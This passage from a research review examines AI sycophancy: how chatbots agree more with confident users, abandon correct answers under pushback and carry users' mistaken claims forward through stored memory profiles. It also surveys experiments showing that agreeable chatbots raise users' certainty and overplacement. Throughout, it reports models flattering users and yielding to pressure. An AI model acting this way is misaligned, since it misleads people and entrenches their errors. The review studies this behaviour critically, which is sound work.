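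Models also agree more with confident users who are right, as they should. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence, so a model can reasonably move some way towards it. The blackjack study showed that confidence is somewhat informative about knowledge, so a model that gives confident users a little more weight may be more accurate on average. This approach fails for overconfident users, because "I'm very sure" alone does not distinguish them from people who know the answer.

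Not every model follows the rule anyway. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, nudged six models towards or away from an answer with low, medium or high certainty. Their score is

S = log₁₀ (how often the model gives the answer when nudged towards it ÷ how often it gives it when nudged away).

A score of 0 means that the nudge has no effect, and 0.3 means that the model gives the answer twice as often when nudged towards it as when nudged against it. Scores generally rose with the user's expressed certainty. When Mistral Large 3 judged whether people had behaved badly in a personal conflict, nudges phrased as commands scored 0.27 at low certainty and 0.64 at high certainty, meaning it gave the answer about 1.9 and 4.4 times as often. But commands were the only phrasing for which the score rose steadily in all six models, and a model that obeys a command may be following instructions rather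 than deferring to confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate questions. At high certainty it scored −0.35, so it gave an answer less than half as often when the user pushed for it as when the user pushed against it.

Overconfident users may also draw more agreement by arguing back when a model disagrees. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of small open models, including base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The base models already leaned towards a claim in the prompt, but they largely kept their answers when the user simply objected. Every version with assistant training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the trained versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely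 held ones. Someone who objects to every disagreement could therefore get agreement even on subjects the model handles well. Overconfident people probably object more often, but this study involved no people and so could not test that.

### Simulated political users

Tarimanishvili (2026), in *Large Language Models and Polarization*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, simulated whole conversations. GPT-4 played American voters, and GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, replied ten times in each of 1,400 chats. The design had seven political positions from hard left to hard right, but the final version dropped the neutral one. A Claude model rated each reply from 0 to 1 on three measures, which Tarimanishvili combined:

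reinforcement = agreement + emotional validation − challenge

In political chats with no instruction to be supportive, reinforcement averaged about 0.71 for simulated voters who leaned slightly left or right, 0.82 for those clearly on the left or right, and 0.84 for the hard left and hard right. Most of the increase came between a slight leaning and a clear position. Tarimanishvili had also told the slightly leaning voters to sound hesitant, the clearly partisan ones to sound moderately confident, and the most extreme ones to speak with strong conviction, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of holding more extreme views from the effect of sounding more certain. Either way, the pattern resembles that in *Ask Don't Tell*, where conviction added little once the user had stated a belief.

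Simulated voters also varied in confirmation bias. Those with a strong bias dismissed counterarguments and steered the chat back to their own position, while those with a weak bias asked for opposing views. Reinforcement averaged 0.817 for the more biased half and 0.785 for the less biased half. The two groups differed in what they asked for, and a person can ask only for supporting arguments without being overconfident.

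These data have serious problems. The thesis reports that the extremity of a voter's messages was the strongest predictor of reinforcement, but its published code calculates "message extremity" by multiplying the voter's assigned ideology by a random number, without reading the message. According to a comment in the code, an AI model also rated extremity in practice. The code would produce 1,200 chats instead of 1,400, and it requests ratings to two decimal places, whereas the printed data contain ratings such as 0.3760795. The published code therefore probably did not produce the published data. No human checked the ratings. The thesis gives reason to repeat the experiment, but it adds very little to the evidence that models favor confident users.

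### Memory and user profiles

In the tests described so far, the model had no information about the user beyond the current conversation. Many chatbots now also draw on earlier chats, often through a short stored profile. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks as they would normally use a chatbot. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

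The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a profile drawn from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with profile (points) |
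|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Each profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have contributed more to the profiles' large effects than the information about the student did. Context unrelated to the user can also increase sycophancy. Conversations from a public dataset, with no personal details, raised it by 5 to 15 points in three of the models.

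Political explanations followed a different pattern. Students rated how closely explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views. Giving the models the conversations as context made no significant difference overall, but the match was closer when the model could accurately infer a student's politics. People who state their opinions freely may therefore get explanations closer to their own views. The study shows that personalization can increase agreement, but Jain and colleagues did not measure the students' confidence, so it does not show whether the increase is larger for overconfident people.

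A stored profile could still carry one person's certainty into later answers. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that antibiotics cure flu, and insists when it disagrees. The memory system stores a note that he believes this. A month later, he asks what he should take for flu. Open questions like this drew almost no sycophancy in *Ask Don't Tell*, but here the model also receives the note, which repeats Ben's old assertion and leaves out the chatbot's objection.

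Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that memory systems lose objections in this way. They simulated chats in which a user expressed a misconception, ran the chats through three commercial memory systems, and then asked a model a related question. On moral questions, 5.7% of GPT-5.2's previously correct answers switched to the user's mistaken view when the model saw the whole earlier chat, and 41.2% switched when it saw only the notes from a memory system called Mem0. On science questions the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

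The simulated user's response to being corrected made a large difference. On the moral questions with Mem0, 42.1% of correct answers switched if the assistant had pushed back and the user had held firm, but only 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake. The assistant's pushback alone hardly helped, since 43.7% switched when it had supported the user. Another system, Zep, retained more of what the assistant said, and pushback did reduce switching with that system.

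This is the most plausible way for memory to expose overconfident people to more agreement. A person who is too sure to concede leaves the misconception in the profile, where it can influence answers for months. However, the simulated users differed only in whether they conceded, and a real person might refuse out of pride or because the chatbot explained itself badly. Holding firm also helps users who are right. When the stored belief was correct, Mem0's notes corrected most of the models' wrong answers to the moral questions.

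The effect can spread beyond the original subject. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) used 1,600 tasks to test AI agents that write notes about their users. A note recording a user's claim raised the failure rate by about 20 percentage points, even when the later chat was about a different field. In tests with one model, MiniMax-M3, fixing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation.

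Memory could also narrow the gap between hesitant and confident users. If Ana says that antibiotics might help with flu and the system records that she believes they do, her profile will look the same as Ben's. The system would then agree with her more than it would have if it had relied on her own wording.

### From confident wording to overconfident people

With simulated users, researchers can change only the wording of a message and attribute a difference in replies to that change, but simulations cannot show how overconfident people actually write. A doctor who is right about antibiotics may write "I'm certain", and so may someone who is blunt about everything. An overconfident person may just ask a question, expecting the answer to confirm her view. Overprecision might show up as "I'm sure" and overplacement as a claim to know more than most people, but overestimating one's past performance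 leaves no obvious trace in a message about something else.

How much extra agreement overconfident users receive depends on how differently they write and how much those differences affect the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that they phrase 60% of their messages as assertions and other people phrase 40% that way. If replies to assertions score 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, as in *Ask Don't Tell*, overconfident users would receive replies that score about 5 points higher on average (0.2 × 24). To get real figures, researchers would have to measure people's overconfidence and then collect their messages.

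Extra agreement from ordinary chatbots would also affect how to interpret experiments on people. Many of these compare a baseline chatbot with one instructed to be agreeable. If the baseline already agrees with overconfident users most of the time, the instruction adds less agreement for them than for other users. Their beliefs might then differ little between the two conditions, so they would look resistant to sycophancy even though they had received a lot of it in both.

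## Experiments on opinions and personal conflicts

Experiments with human participants are needed to show how a chatbot's agreement affects people's beliefs, since tests on models can only show how often it agrees. Most experiments on political opinions and personal conflicts have found that people are surer of themselves after talking with an agreeable chatbot. The size of this effect depends heavily on what the researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with. The experiments show much less about which users change most, partly because researchers rarely measured anything close to overconfidence before the chat.

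### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o, chosen at random. One version was a baseline chatbot, one was instructed to validate the participant's view of gun control, one was instructed to question it, and one talked about owning cats and dogs, as a control. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the chat.

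The agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and attitude certainty by 4.04, according to Iyer's summary. The chatbot that questioned people's views lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. The baseline chatbot had no significant effect on extremity, though the researchers had expected it to make views more extreme as well. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the other two experiments. In the second, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people.

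Iyer's October 2025 account of the disagreeable chatbots mentions only a fall in extremity, while the paper's abstract and Hedrih's January 2026 article also report a fall in certainty.

The agreeable chatbots also made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few minutes of talking about gun control can't make anyone more intelligent, so the higher ratings are evidence that agreeable AI causes overplacement, a form of overconfidence in which people overrate themselves relative to others. They don't show whether people who already overrated themselves were easier to influence.

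Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found weaker effects with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They had 200 Americans discuss three milder policy questions: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant talked to one of four versions of the model. One put accuracy first, one was a baseline chatbot, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The researchers told the accuracy-first version that a user repeating a claim more forcefully was not providing new evidence. They told the strongly sycophantic version never to tell users they were wrong.

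Before the experiment, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions, to check that the instructions worked. The table shows how often each version still gave the correct answer at the end, followed by the results for real participants.

| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions in which the opinion became more extreme | Discussions in which confidence fell |
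|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and the version they talked to made no significant difference to how often this happened or to the average change in confidence. The clearest result was that the odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with the accuracy-first version as with the baseline. This result is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 times, and the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

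In the last column, confidence fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the baseline. If agreement protects people's confidence, the strongly sycophantic version should have had the fewest falls. The baseline's 3.6% may be low by chance, since it amounts to only about five discussions if the 600 were spread evenly over the four versions.

Naveed and Fain's experiment had only about 50 people per version, which was probably too few to detect an effect like the one Rathje and colleagues found. That effect, a rise of 4.04 percentage points in certainty, is equivalent to about 0.16 points on Naveed and Fain's five-point confidence scale. Their results are therefore compatible both with no effect of sycophancy and with an effect as large as in the earlier experiments.

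### Personal conflicts and moral dilemmas

The largest effects appeared in experiments on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. The readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either approved of their behavior or agreed with the readers. Study 2a also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and study 2b varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it.

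In study 3, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants in all three studies rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, such as by apologizing.

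| Study | People | Conflict | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 800 | Real | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict fit these ratings. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

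Each effect in the table is the difference between approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants how right they felt before the reply, so the results don't show how much approval alone raised their conviction. Another problem is that nobody knows who was in the right in Study 3, because the researchers asked for ambiguous disputes. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so approving of their actions would not have been sycophantic and condemning them would have been a mistake. The imagined conflicts mostly avoid this problem because readers had agreed on a verdict, although that verdict reflects the norms of one internet forum.

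Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, measured confidence before and after a chat with GPT-4o, but had only 31 participants, all in South Korea and with some experience of AI. Each participant discussed three moral dilemmas with the chatbot, such as whether to tell a friend before her wedding that her fiancé had been unfaithful. For one dilemma, the chatbot praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. For another, it withheld judgment and emphasized that the decision was the participant's own. For the third, it set out the pros and cons of both options and asked challenging questions. The researchers varied which dilemma went with which style.

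Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.0 points after praise, 8.4 after withheld judgment and 4.7 after the balanced discussion. Participants switched to the other option in only 3 of the 93 chats (3.2%). A study that recorded only decisions would therefore have found almost no effect, even though people became more certain of the decisions they had already made. They also reported less openness to other views after both sycophantic styles than after the balanced one. The researchers asked about openness only after each chat, so these answers don't show whether people who were less open-minded beforehand gained more confidence.

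### The choice of comparison

All of these experiments measure the effect of agreement as a difference between two groups, so a large effect can come from the agreeable chatbot, the comparison chatbot or both. Cheng and colleagues' three studies illustrate this. They report each difference in feeling "in the right" both in points and as a percentage, so readers can estimate each group's average from the two figures.

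| Study | Average after disapproval | Average after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2a, imagined conflict | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 2b, imagined conflict | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 3, real conflict | 4.2 | 5.2 |

People who received approval ended up almost equally sure of themselves in all three studies. The effect was twice as large in study 2a as in study 3 because the averages after disapproval were so different. People who imagined a conflict accepted that they were probably in the wrong, whereas people discussing their own conflict stayed slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4 after eight rounds with a chatbot that called their behavior unjustified. People may have resisted criticism more when the conflict was real, but the settings differed in other ways too, and without initial ratings it is impossible to say how far either group moved.

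An experiment like Cheng and colleagues', which compares approval with criticism, could make overconfident users look less vulnerable to sycophancy than other users only because they reject criticism. Suppose that approval leaves both groups at 5.2, and that criticism brings overconfident users down to 4.5 and the others to 3.5. The effect of approval compared with criticism would then be 0.7 points for overconfident users and 1.7 for the others.

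Rathje and colleagues' control chat about pets helps separate the effects of agreement and disagreement. Compared with the control, agreement raised extremity by 2.68 points and disagreement lowered it by 2.28. Comparing only the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots would have shown a gap of about 5 points, nearly half of it due to disagreement. Conversely, an experiment that compares an agreeable chatbot only with a baseline chatbot can miss an effect that the two share. Conlon and Schwardmann address this in their experiments on decisions by comparing both kinds of chatbot with a control.

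Naveed and Fain's experiment had no such control. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on the five-point scale across all versions. The chatbots' agreement could have caused this, but so could spending a few minutes thinking about the topic or answering the question again. The baseline version was also far from neutral, agreeing with the user's stated view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three sets of two-answer questions, where 50% would mean no leaning towards the user. This left limited room for an instruction to be sycophantic to increase agreement, which may be why neither sycophantic version differed from the baseline in its effects on opinions.

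Researchers have trouble making a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often interpreted supposedly neutral replies as approval. Ryu and colleagues similarly found that a chatbot that declined to judge raised confidence almost as much as one that praised the participant. Some participants said in interviews that they had taken its silence as tacit approval, though most found its refusal to take a position insincere. Ryu and colleagues use "neutral" for a different version, which asked challenging questions and so was closer to a mild critic. Experiments that compare sycophantic AI with "neutral" AI can therefore measure quite different things.

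### Topics, facts and flattery

The topic determines how much a chatbot can add to what people already think. Many Americans have heard the arguments about gun control and abortion for years, and a short chat is unlikely to present a new one. Someone imagining a stranger's family quarrel has no earlier opinion to defend, and the chatbot's reply is the only outside view available. This is probably one reason the imagined conflicts produced such large differences, but no experiment has had the same people take part in both kinds of conversation with the same instructions. Effect sizes are also hard to compare across studies because one uses percentage points, another uses a seven-point scale, and the comparison groups differ.

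Models may also be less likely to follow instructions to agree with users when the topic is political. In Naveed and Fain's tests before the experiment, both sycophantic versions sided with users less often on political statements than on statements about philosophy or language research. The same instruction can therefore produce weaker sycophancy in a political experiment than in one on another subject.

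In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy changes political views. They made agreeable and disagreeable chatbots that either gave facts or only agreed or disagreed. People's attitudes were more extreme after the agreeable chatbot than after the disagreeable one when the chatbots gave facts, but did not differ in extremity when they gave none. The researchers conclude that a one-sided choice of facts drives the change in beliefs, while validation mainly makes the chat more enjoyable.

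This fits Batista and Griffiths' model, in which users become more certain because the chatbot chooses evidence to suit their view. But the comparison between the two fact-giving chatbots has the same ambiguity as Cheng and colleagues' studies. The supporting facts may have made people more extreme, the opposing facts may have made them more moderate, or both may have happened. The result also doesn't rule out that validation matters on subjects where facts are scarce.

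In a personal conflict, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it has few independent facts to select from, but it can still focus on one person's perspective. In study 3, the approving version encouraged users to think about the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, significantly less often than the disapproving version. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrow focus made people less willing to repair the relationship. They identified the pattern in an exploratory analysis. The two versions also gave different verdicts, so the data can't separate the effect of the narrow focus from that of the verdict.

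If people notice that a chatbot is flattering them, they may discount what it says. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan Sun and Ting Wang had people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either kept its initial position or shifted it towards the participant's, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants became skeptical of the chatbot that both shifted its position and paid compliments. Those whose chatbot shifted its position in a neutral tone noticed the change much less, and often considered the chatbot more authentic for it. The findings concern trust rather than attitudes to self-driving cars, so they don't show that the neutral chatbot entrenched anyone's beliefs, but they suggest that making a chatbot more flattering won't always make it more persuasive. An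 experiment with an extremely sycophantic chatbot could therefore underestimate the effect of a subtler one.

General distrust of AI did not protect people in Cheng and colleagues' study 2b. Participants trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but approval made them more convinced they were in the right by about the same amount whether or not they believed this. People can distrust AI in general without expecting a chatbot to be biased in their favor, and they need that expectation to discount sycophancy as the users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model do. Rathje and colleagues' participants seem to have lacked it. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which would lead them to discount the replies that might have corrected them.

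Participants can also fail to notice disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers asked people after a political conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but participants recognized disagreement less reliably than agreement, especially disagreement from a chatbot on their own political side. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone made its disagreement less obvious. The main results held when the analysis included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Without such a check, a weak effect could mean either that people resisted the chatbot or that they never realized it disagreed.

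The length of the conversation may also matter. Naveed and Fain's participants exchanged an average of only 3.4 messages with the chatbot per topic. The strongly sycophantic version gave in dramatically when a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, but participants who never pushed back would have seen little of that behavior.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They studied how people experienced their relationships. Nobody has yet shown whether the small rise in certainty after one political chat grows, levels off or fades over weeks of use.

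### Which users changed most

An average rise of 4 points in certainty could mean that everyone became 4 points surer, or that one person in ten became 40 points surer and nobody else changed. The two cases have very different implications for vulnerable users. Researchers could begin to distinguish them by comparing how much the changes vary within each group, because a strongly affected minority would make them vary more after the agreeable chat than after the control chat.

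Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues rated their certainty before the chat, so the data could show whether people who started out more certain changed more, but the published summaries give averages for whole groups. This comparison would still test the effect of certainty rather than overconfidence, because nobody can score an opinion on abortion as correct or incorrect. To identify people whose confidence exceeds their knowledge, researchers would have to add factual questions about the topic and ask how sure people are of each answer.

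Cheng and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out who is affected. They recorded age, gender, race, five broad personality traits, attitudes to AI, how much people used it, and how many AI models they had heard of. Approval still affected people's sense of being in the right and their willingness to repair after the researchers controlled for these characteristics and tested them as moderators. They conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible".

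The evidence supports this conclusion in the sense that the effect is not confined to an unusually vulnerable group, but it doesn't show that everyone is equally susceptible. Approval could affect every group and still affect overconfident people twice as much. Cheng and colleagues could not have detected this because none of the characteristics on their list measures overconfidence. Their personality scores are also rough, since they used only ten questions, two for each trait.

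Their sample was also small for finding moderators, as Gelman's arithmetic about interactions implies. In study 3, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on feeling in the right runs from 0.81 to 1.26, so the standard error is about 0.115. For a trait that divides the sample in half, the standard error of the difference in effect between the halves is about twice that, or 0.23. The difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.64 points, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect had been 0.71 in one half and 1.35 in the other, the study would still have had a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

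Two moderators stood out. In study 2b, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, with interaction coefficients of 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for willingness to repair. In study 2a, approval had a larger effect on how right people felt if they had positive attitudes to AI, with a coefficient of 0.30. Participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, which may have influenced their judgment, so these findings may not be evidence about gullible users.

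Suppose that half of the people in each group find the reply convincing, and that they call the adviser objective only for that reason. People convinced by approval rate themselves 6, people convinced by disapproval rate themselves 3, and everyone else stays at 4.5. Approval then appears to have an effect of 3 points among people who call the adviser objective and no effect among the others. The analysis would show a large interaction even though seeing the adviser as objective had not made anybody easier to persuade. Attitudes to AI are a more general measure, but according to the preprint, participants also reported those after the reply, and approving replies increased their trust in the AI. To avoid the problem, researchers would have to measure both before the reply, for example by asking how objective people expect a chatbot to be.

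Study 3 by Cheng and colleagues may also have left out some of the users whose overconfidence would be most relevant to a personal conflict. Participants had to remember a conflict very similar to one of four examples, which included excluding someone and making someone uncomfortable. Of the 1,713 people recruited, 881 did not qualify. Some had probably never had such a conflict, but others may have failed to recall one because they were convinced that they never treat others badly.

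Before each discussion, Naveed and Fain asked participants how confident they were and how familiar they were with the topic. Their main results compare the four versions of the chatbot and don't divide participants by either answer. With about 50 people per version, comparing participants by confidence or familiarity would have been reliable only if the differences were very large. Participants who started near the top of the confidence scale also couldn't have reported much of an increase.

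In Ryu and colleagues' interviews, participants said they valued validation when they had already made up their minds and challenging questions when they were unsure, a difference that the experiments' averages can't show. One said that some comforting rationalization would make a person who had already decided feel much lighter. This evidence is from a small group and is about what people want, so it doesn't show that validation changes confident people's beliefs more than other people's. But it suggests that confident people may seek out agreement when they can choose. Rathje and colleagues found that people in general preferred agreeable chatbots and chose them over disagreeable ones. Random assignment removes that choice so that researchers can measure the effect of agreement itself. Outside an experiment, confident people could become more entrenched just because they choose more agreeable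 chatbots.

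## Experiments on reasoning tasks and decisions

Experiments on opinions and quarrels can show that agreement made people more confident, but not that it made them overconfident. A puzzle with a correct answer lets researchers compare confidence with accuracy, and a decision about money shows whether a chat changes what people do. Two large experiments from 2026 used these designs, and their results seem to contradict each other. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people who used an ordinary chatbot rarely found the right answer and became more confident in their own. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot took its users' side, yet their decisions became more moderate.

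### A hidden rule about three numbers

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason gave 29 people the numbers 2-4-6 and told them the numbers followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and an experimenter told them whether each set fit. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), just 6 people announced the right rule on their first try, although 21 found it eventually.

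The task is hard because people tend to test sets that fit what they already think. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, hears that it fits, and becomes surer. But 8-10-12 also fits the real rule, so it could not have exposed the mistake, while 1-2-3 would have.

Batista and Griffiths changed the game so that a chatbot chose the sets. They recruited 557 people to play with GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Each person saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot then presented another set, and the person guessed and rated again. The game ended after one more set and a third rating.

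The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. The examples below are for someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two.

| How the chatbot chose its sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess (2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess (8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
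| Default GPT-5.1, told only to run the game | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version had instructions to praise the person's thinking but none about which numbers to present, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

The random sets were the only unbiased evidence, and people who saw them found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. They also did better than people whose chatbot tried to prove them wrong. One likely reason is that a counterexample such as 2-8-14 still goes up in equal steps, so a person can change the guess slightly and keep the rest. A random set such as 14-2-8 rules out many guesses at once.

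About 16% of the people who saw random evidence gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw sets that fit their guess. This difference in dropout is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group had left without a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

The evidence that the default chatbot behaves like one told to confirm every guess is weaker. Batista and Griffiths call the two equivalent because their results differed by less than a preset margin, but for the rate of finding the rule, that margin was about 12 percentage points in either direction. With success rates of 6% and 8%, even a large relative difference would fall within that margin.

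The published averages also put limits on how overconfident people were at the end. Average confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher, since confidence can't go below 0. Because assignment was random, the default group probably started at about the same level, which would mean it finished at 62 or higher. Only 5.9% of its members were right, so their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by at least 56 points. The random group started from at most 100, so it finished no higher than 43. In that group 29.5% were right, so average confidence exceeded accuracy by at most about 14 points.

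Most of the default group's overconfidence therefore existed before the chatbot presented anything. The default chatbot added about 5 points, whereas two sets of random numbers removed most of the overconfidence. In this experiment, agreement preserved much more overconfidence than it created.

Batista and Griffiths don't report whether people's starting confidence predicted how much they changed. Their data are well suited to testing this. Few people had found the rule even by the end, so differences in their first confidence ratings must mostly reflect overprecision about this puzzle rather than knowledge of the answer.

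Comparing the effect between people who were initially more and less confident would have two weaknesses. First, the confidence changes in the default and random groups differed by 62 points overall, and the study could reliably detect a difference in that effect between more and less confident people only if it were at least about 27 points. Second, someone who starts at 40 cannot fall by 57, so random evidence would appear to affect confident people more just because they have further to fall.

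### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran their experiment in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults. Each person made ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that economists often study. The decisions included sharing $3 with a stranger, dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and estimating a tax bill. Most decisions could affect a real payment.

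After reading about a decision, participants clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. For the decision about the $3, the options were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". They then made the decision, either without a chat or after talking to one of two chatbots for about three minutes. Each person went through all three conditions over the ten decisions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

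To measure sycophancy, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the arguments in each of about 10,000 chats. Of the arguments the baseline chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

The main outcome was the gap in average choice between people leaning one way ("up") and people leaning the other way ("down"). To combine choices measured in dollars, percentages and hours, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of choices made without a chat.

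| In standard deviations | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift among people leaning up | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Shift among people leaning down | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

With the baseline chatbot, the choices of people who leaned high and people who leaned low moved toward each other, shrinking the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, compared with no AI. If the standard deviation of gifts to the stranger were $1, people who leaned generous and people who leaned ungenerous would have ended 81 cents apart instead of $1.03. The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this convergence, but it did not push people further apart than they were without AI.

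Two of the published transcripts show how this can happen. Both participants leaned towards putting little into a fund shared with two strangers. The baseline chatbot told one of them that each dollar contributed would bring back only 40 cents, but also suggested a moderate contribution to stay true to their generous instincts. That person put in $1.61 of their $3. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other that their past disappointments were a valuable guide, and that person contributed nothing.

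The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, showed even marginal evidence of divergence. The size of the effect is less certain. Three tasks offered only two options, so a slight loss of certainty could flip a choice and count as a large move. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about each option instead of their choices in those tasks, the estimated convergence fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

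In a survey that closed in April 2026, *AI sycophancy and decision-making*, the same two economists described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to predict the result. When asked to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, 82% predicted divergence, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. The survey mentioned sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have encouraged some respondents to expect harm.

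### Certainty, direction and accuracy

After each decision, participants reported how sure they were that their choice, give or take a small amount, was the best one for them. They also reported how sure they were about the general direction, for instance that the right gift was above $1.50. The two answers can diverge. For example, someone who leaned towards a large gift might settle on $1.60 and feel certain of that amount, but be much less certain than before that a large gift was right.

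| Effect compared with no chat (standard deviations) | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in confidence about the direction | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Certainty of having chosen well, subjective tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Certainty of having chosen well, objective tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Size of errors, objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |

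With the baseline chatbot, confidence in the initial leaning did not diverge, but people still became surer that they had chosen well. They had some reason to be surer on the seven objective tasks, which had a correct answer, because their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. However, certainty and accuracy are on different scales, so these figures don't show whether certainty rose by more than the improvement warranted.

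The more sycophantic chatbot produced something closer to belief entrenchment. People on each side became more confident that they were right, and the gap in confidence grew by 0.12 standard deviations, but their choices moved no further apart. Ryu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their moral dilemmas.

On objective tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot raised users' certainty about as much as the baseline did but may have improved their accuracy less, which would mean more overconfidence. The evidence for this is weak because the estimated reduction in errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations depending on the statistical adjustments, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

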